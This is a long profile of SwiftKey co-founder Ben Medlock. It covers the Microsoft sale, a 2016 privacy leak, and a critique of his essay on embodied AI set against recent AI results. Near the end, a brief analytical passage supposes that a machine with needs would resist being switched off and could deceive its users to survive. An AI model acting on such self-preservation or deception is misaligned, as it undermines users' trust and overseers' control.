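Investors would eventually have wanted to cash in, through either a stock market flotation or a sale. According to VentureBeat, a sale always made more sense because SwiftKey never felt like a billion-dollar business that would excite stock market investors. In his quoted remarks, Medlock weighs a sale against staying independent but doesn't directly discuss a flotation.

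SwiftKey's finances were probably a bigger reason for the sale than Medlock's explanation suggests. The $17.5 million raised in 2013 was worth about £11 million, and two years of losses at the 2014 rate would have used up nearly all of it. Reynolds said more plainly that Microsoft took away the pressure to earn revenue in the short term. He also said that he and Medlock disagreed most in 2015 and 2016, over how to balance keeping the business running with building the technology they wanted. Microsoft's funding made that choice less urgent.

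The price was never official. Petri's *Microsoft Acquires Software Keyboard Maker SwiftKey* notes that Microsoft declined to disclose it, and attributes the figure of $250 million in cash to a TechCrunch report. Other outlets repeated the figure, and the government's news story presented it once as fact and once as a report. When an audience member put the figure to Reynolds in 2017, he neither confirmed nor corrected it.

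### Medlock at Microsoft

Medlock became a senior group lead at Microsoft in March 2016 and stayed until November 2017, according to his CV. He writes that he moved a team of more than 100 people into the company. SwiftKey had employed about 150, and Reynolds said most of those who didn't move worked in support functions that Microsoft already had.

The team joined Microsoft's research division (Fortune, 2016). By 2017 Medlock was leading product development, Reynolds handled business development and marketing, and both reported to the head of a group that also worked on a camera app. The team kept releasing updates every two weeks, including the one that introduced the neural network. Reynolds said that the number of people using SwiftKey under its own name had doubled since the sale. His main complaint was that approving a new supplier now took more than two months.

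Medlock's main personal honour also came in 2016. Queen Elizabeth II made him a Member of the Order of the British Empire (MBE) "for services to Technology" in the Birthday Honours of 11 June, according to the official notice, The Gazette's *Order of the British Empire* (2016). His CV wrongly gives the year as 2017. Reynolds received the same honour with the same citation, according to The London Gazette's *Birthday Honours List* (2016).

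Medlock also lists an award for the most innovative mobile app of 2012 among his accomplishments. The GSMA, the trade association for mobile networks, gave that award to SwiftKey rather than to him, according to its list of winners (GSMA, 2012). *Dr Ben Medlock MBE*, a profile, mentions that Fast Company ranked SwiftKey as the world's sixth most innovative mobile business.

In July 2016 some users saw strangers' email addresses and phone numbers among their predictions. The Register's *No need to panic, says SwiftKey, as email addresses, phone numbers appear* (2016) quotes a Reddit user who had never typed German but was getting someone else's German suggestions, and who complained of losing a three-language dictionary built up over almost four years. SwiftKey let people back up their personal language models online and copy them to other devices. The Independent's *SwiftKey security scare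 after people using smart keyboard see other people’s data* explains that these backups had apparently been mixed up, so some keyboards predicted words from another person's typing.

SwiftKey switched off the online backup and updated its apps so that they no longer predicted email addresses. In a statement published by The Next Web (2016), the company said that only "a few" customers had noticed the problem, called it an "inconvenience" and denied that it was a security issue. A personal model is useful because it contains what its owner types, including names and addresses. There was no sign of a break-in, but showing these details to a stranger is still a breach of privacy.

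### The keyboard in 2026

Microsoft still develops SwiftKey, nine years after Medlock left. It withdrew the iPhone version in October 2022 but brought it back six weeks later, citing customer feedback. In August 2026 it redesigned that version to match Apple's current style, and some users complained of missing characters and crashes, according to CHIP Online's *Microsoft sonunda Liquid Glass'a geçti, şikayetler gecikmedi* (2026).

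Online backup now requires a Microsoft account. Microsoft scheduled the retirement of separate SwiftKey accounts for 31 May 2026 and moved backups to OneDrive, its storage service. People who had signed in through Google or Apple had to save their data by then or lose it, according to Android Authority's *PSA* (2026).

The Android app received an update as recently as 24 November 2026. In September, *SwiftKey’s answer to Gboard’s Rambler mode has one big privacy advantage* (Gangwar and AssembleDebug, 2026) described a new dictation mode, found in the app's test version, that turns rambling speech into punctuated text. Unlike Google's equivalent, SwiftKey's mode works entirely offline.

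## What has Medlock done and argued since the sale?

In March 2017, while still at Microsoft, Medlock published *The body is the missing link for truly intelligent machines* in the online magazine Aeon. The essay is his main public statement about artificial intelligence (AI). In it, he argues for embodiment, the view that intelligence depends on having a body with needs of its own, not only on processing symbols.

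### The argument of the essay

Medlock begins with the view, which he thinks is wrong, that the mind is a layer on top of more primitive machinery. The view is tempting because conscious thought feels different from a heartbeat or a rumbling stomach. If it were right, engineers could build the top layer alone and bypass "the messy flesh that characterises organic life". In *It's the body, stupid*, Cocks (2017) recommended this passage to readers interested in the philosophy of pain.

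Medlock understood the appeal of the layered picture because SwiftKey had been trying to imitate the way people understand and use language. He was proud of the system it built for Stephen Hawking, but the work mostly reminded him how far away human-like AI was. His experience is weak evidence that such AI needs a body, because SwiftKey's old engine was tiny and used very little context, which could explain its failings just as well.

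He then argues that AI went wrong in the 1950s, when researchers tried to imitate conscious reasoning with symbols and logical rules. They could encode the fact that a cat is an animal as a formula, then combine many such formulas to work out whether a cat is likely to chase a mouse. Medlock's example of an early success is SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970. Its users moved blocks around a virtual world by typing instructions in English. Medlock writes that the method failed outside such simple worlds because real concepts are ambiguous. Researchers later switched to machine learning, in which programs find patterns in large amounts of data. He gives this approach much more credit but thinks it still leaves out the body.

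Medlock next compares a human cell to a jumbo jet, which has about as many components, and stresses how long the cell took to evolve. He illustrates the timescale with an image from John McPhee's *Basin and Range* (1981): if a person's outstretched arms represent the history of the Earth, one stroke of a nail file would remove all of human history. He then cites James Shapiro, a biologist at the University of Chicago, who argued in 2005 that cells help an organism adapt by changing their own DNA in response to their surroundings. As support, Medlock mentions that immune cells alter their DNA to make antibodies, and that at least 43% of the human genome is DNA that can move from one place to another.

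Medlock represents Shapiro fairly, but these facts don't establish Shapiro's theory. Immune cells do edit their DNA, but a person's children don't inherit the edits. Nearly all the mobile DNA in the human genome lost its ability to move long ago, and most biologists still explain adaptation by mutation and natural selection. The essay's argument doesn't depend on Shapiro's theory, however, only on the uncontroversial premise that cells sense their surroundings and respond in ways that keep the organism alive.

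Medlock admits it is "a bit of a leap" from cells to the kind of intelligence that interests AI researchers. He connects the two in a passage reprinted in MindBlog's *Is the body the missing link for truly intelligent machines?* (2017). Long before our ancestors could think, he writes, their cells were reading data from the environment and cooperating to build self-sustaining agents. He concludes that people perceive the world only as it appears to an organism with their needs, not as it objectively is.

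Here he quotes the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who wrote in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that nature "appears to have built" rationality out of "the apparatus of biological regulation" as well as on top of it. Biological regulation means the processes that keep body temperature, blood sugar and so on within safe limits. Medlock's quotation is slightly less cautious than Damasio's original wording.

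Medlock argued that a program might need millions of photos to recognise cats reliably, whereas a person who thinks of a cat can picture how it moves, hear it purr and anticipate the scratch. He concluded that people approach a new problem with most of the hard work already done, while an algorithm starts "from scratch" each time. He knew of research on inductive transfer, reusing what a program has learned on one task to help with another, but doubted that it could capture anything as rich as our models of our own bodies. He saw little hope of human-level AI unless researchers gave algorithms some kind of long-term, embodied relationship with their environment.

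He also complained that few AI researchers had embraced these ideas. That was truer of language researchers like him than of roboticists. According to Robohub's *From disembodied bytes to robots that think and act like humans*, cognitive scientists, and especially roboticists, had strongly challenged the "disembodied" approach behind IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and its quiz-playing program Watson.

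### Can a machine perform well without a body?

The essay conflates the claim that machines without bodies can't perform at a high intellectual level with the claim that they can't understand things as people do. The two claims need different evidence.

Medlock knew that machines could excel at particular tasks and mentioned their victories at chess and Go. He traced the flexibility and power of human intelligence to the struggle for bodily survival. A fair test of his claim about performance is therefore whether a general-purpose program can do well at many hard, unrelated tasks.

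Such programs now exist. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to point in every direction, for any number of dimensions. The proof passed a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every logical step. The same announcement included a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption on which computer scientists had based hundreds of results. These results are evidence against the view that high-level reasoning requires a body.

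Language models have also begun to deal with the physical world, where Medlock could argue that a body matters more than it does in a subject as abstract as mathematics. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, controlled a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

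An earlier version of Astra had already controlled a physical robot. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm, gave it paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams called the results after five attempts "astonishingly good". According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models held the top two places in a ranking of robot-control systems in November 2026, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

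These results count against Medlock's remark that an algorithm starts from scratch each time. A language model can apply a great deal of general knowledge from its training to a new task, so it needs little data specific to that task. This is inductive transfer, the approach he doubted, and it has worked much better than he expected.

His view that controlling a body is hard is better supported. Playground reports that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are still unsolved. On five benchmarks it has tracked since January 2025, the best system could complete only 43% of the tasks at least four times in five, up from 25% three months earlier. Researchers at Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller, which provided much of the bodily skill.

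The evidence on touch is also mixed. The engineer interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* had expected that a robot would need to sense force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Robots at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, did both by sight alone. Machines seem able to manage with much poorer senses than Medlock thought. But such robots typically learn a task from hundreds of demonstrations by a human operator, which supports Medlock's point that machines need far more examples than people do.

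Another defense of the essay is that language models learn from text written by people with bodies, so they may have absorbed some of what those people learned through their bodies. That is probably true, and it may help explain why the models can control robots at all. But it means that a machine can benefit from people's embodied experience without having a body itself.

### Can it understand as people do?

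None of this settles whether machines can have human-like understanding. Lean checks that each line of a proof follows from the ones before, however the proof was found. The robot test counts completed tasks. A machine with no understanding would get the same score as a person who performed equally well. OpenAI called its manuscripts "raw research data" that experts still had to turn into scientific understanding, but it meant the understanding of mathematicians and other scientists, not the model's.

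The humanoid test involves a body, but whether that makes it more relevant depends on what embodiment means. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, distinguish between having a body and having to maintain one. Most robots don't have to maintain theirs. Their designers decide in advance what they can sense and do, and people build, power and repair them. Beaulieu and Kriegman compare such robots to muscles developed for show, because the robots copy the form of a living body without having to keep themselves alive.

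Beaulieu and Kriegman give the example of a phone with a low battery. A programmer can make it emit increasingly urgent warnings, but the phone has nothing at stake. If the battery runs out, the owner can charge it the next day and the phone will work as well as before. An organism that stops feeding itself dies. Fragility alone isn't enough, because a soufflé collapses without doing anything to prevent it. They emphasize that an organism acts to keep itself going and can develop new abilities in the process.

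They describe an early attempt to build something similar. In the 1950s the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew metal threads in a chemical solution by passing electric current through it. He supplied more current to the threads whose output showed some response to sound. Those threads grew, and the device became sensitive to vibration, although Pask hadn't designed any component to detect it. By contrast, a robot with light sensors will never turn them into smoke detectors, even if that would be useful.

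Medlock's argument depends on the stronger sense of embodiment, in which a system has to maintain itself. His cat example obscures this, because a system might need only cameras, microphones and touch sensors to see, hear and feel a cat. But when he explains why bodies matter, he writes about an organism's needs and the imperative to survive. By that standard, a humanoid robot that a company charges and repairs is hardly closer to human intelligence than a chatbot. The humanoid test is therefore a poor test of his deeper claim, which even a perfect score wouldn't refute.

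Medlock's argument doesn't require flesh, however. An interviewer in The Philosopher's *Artificial bodies and the promise of abstraction* asked whether embodiment has to mean "real meat", or whether an artificial body would do. Medlock begins his essay by discussing flesh but ends by asking only for an embodied relationship between algorithms and their environment. Beaulieu and Kriegman go further, suggesting that a computer program that can't move through physical space might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking robot. They see no reason to think that a machine learns anything uniquely important from physical movement, unless the problem itself is physical.

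Even in this form, Medlock's argument has a gap. Human reason may have developed from the regulation of the body, but it doesn't follow that reason can develop only in that way. Human arithmetic would have the same origin, yet a pocket calculator can add without having any needs. Medlock would have to identify something that people understand because they have needs and that a machine without needs couldn't understand. Hunger, pain and danger are plausible candidates, but it is much harder to see why understanding a theorem about waves would require a risk of dying. His claim is more convincing for some concepts than for intelligence as a whole.

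Giving machines needs could also be dangerous, because a machine that must keep itself going has a reason to resist being switched off. On the day SwiftKey unveiled Hawking's new system in 2014, Hawking warned in a BBC interview that AI could end the human race. Medlock recalls this at the end of his essay. He agreed that people should take the risk of rogue AI seriously, but thought anything approaching human intelligence was still very far off. He doesn't discuss whether his proposal would increase the risk.

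Beaulieu and Kriegman hope to use that motive to make AI safer. If a machine could survive only while it satisfied its users, its drive to survive would lead it to serve them. They suggest this might be a better route to alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people want. But such a machine could also survive by deceiving its users about how well it was serving them, and their proposal gives it a strong incentive to do so.

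### BenevolentAI

Medlock's next job after Microsoft was at BenevolentAI, a British company that uses machine learning to discover drugs. According to his CV, Bold.pro's *Dr. Ben Medlock*, he was its acting chief technology officer from October 2018 to October 2020. He writes that he led technical innovation and product development, restructured a global team of more than 200 people, and introduced a new strategy with measurable targets. These claims come only from the CV, which doesn't describe the old structure or show whether the company met the targets.

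The company was growing when he arrived. UK Tech News' *BenevolentAI appointes former UK minister Joanna Shields new CEO* (2018) reported that the company had raised $115 million in April 2018 and appointed Joanna Shields, a former government minister, as chief executive in May. Its work was also related to Medlock's doctorate. In a 2020 session at ICML, a machine-learning conference, BenevolentAI described a process that began with extracting information from scientific papers and went on to fill gaps in existing knowledge and improve the chemistry of possible drugs. Medlock had worked on a small part of the same problem when he wrote a program to spot speculation in genetics papers.

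BenevolentAI had its best-known success in February 2020. According to *About my current job*, a University of Oxford profile of one of the company's founders, its technology identified baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, as a treatment for patients in hospital with COVID-19. Regulators in the US and several other countries later approved it for COVID-19, and doctors have given it to many thousands of patients. Medlock was in charge of the company's technology at the time, if his dates are right, but his CV doesn't mention the discovery, and nothing else connects him with it personally.

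BusinessCloud reported that the company went public in 2022, announced in May 2023 that it planned to cut 180 jobs, and lost Shields that September. By then Medlock had been gone for almost three years, so these events are weak evidence of the effects of his restructuring.

### Advice and philanthropy

Medlock has worked for himself since January 2021. According to his CV, he advises companies on growth, organisation and technology strategy. The companies are in deep tech (businesses built on new science or engineering), clean tech and financial technology, but the CV does not list them by name.

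He also describes himself as an active donor with Founders Pledge, a charity that encourages entrepreneurs to give away part of what they earn from selling their companies. His giving focuses on global health and development. A Founders Pledge profile confirms the connection but covers only his degrees and SwiftKey, not any gifts. It describes the company's mission in the present tense, which suggests he became involved around the time of the sale or earlier. There is no public figure for how much he has given.

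### The Better Futures Programme

In 2025 Medlock returned to Cambridge as a member of the university's Better Futures Programme. His programme profile, *Ben Medlock*, describes a much broader subject than any he had worked on before. He wanted to study the political and economic roots of the rising costs of an ageing population and a changing climate, growing inequality of wealth, and the nationalism and populism he associates with that inequality. He aimed to find ways to create a fairer society, with more equal opportunities and a stronger sense of shared purpose.

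As part of the plan, Medlock wanted to develop a framework for understanding how advancing AI systems would affect these problems, including the "opportunity and danger" the systems pose to society. The profile doesn't specify which dangers he had in mind or what he thought governments should do about them.

This concern about inequality differs from the one in his 2017 essay, where he discussed the danger of a rogue machine and thought it remote because human-like intelligence was remote. A program that can do a person's job more cheaply can reduce that person's income whether or not it understands anything, has a body or has needs. Medlock could therefore still believe everything he wrote about embodiment and consider the social effects of AI urgent.

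The Cambridge Better Futures Programme says it held a dinner in Cambridge about existential risks in March 2026 and an event about the rapid rise of AI in May. It has also published articles by other participants on its website. Apart from the profile, Medlock appears to have made no public statement about AI or its risks in 2025 or 2026.
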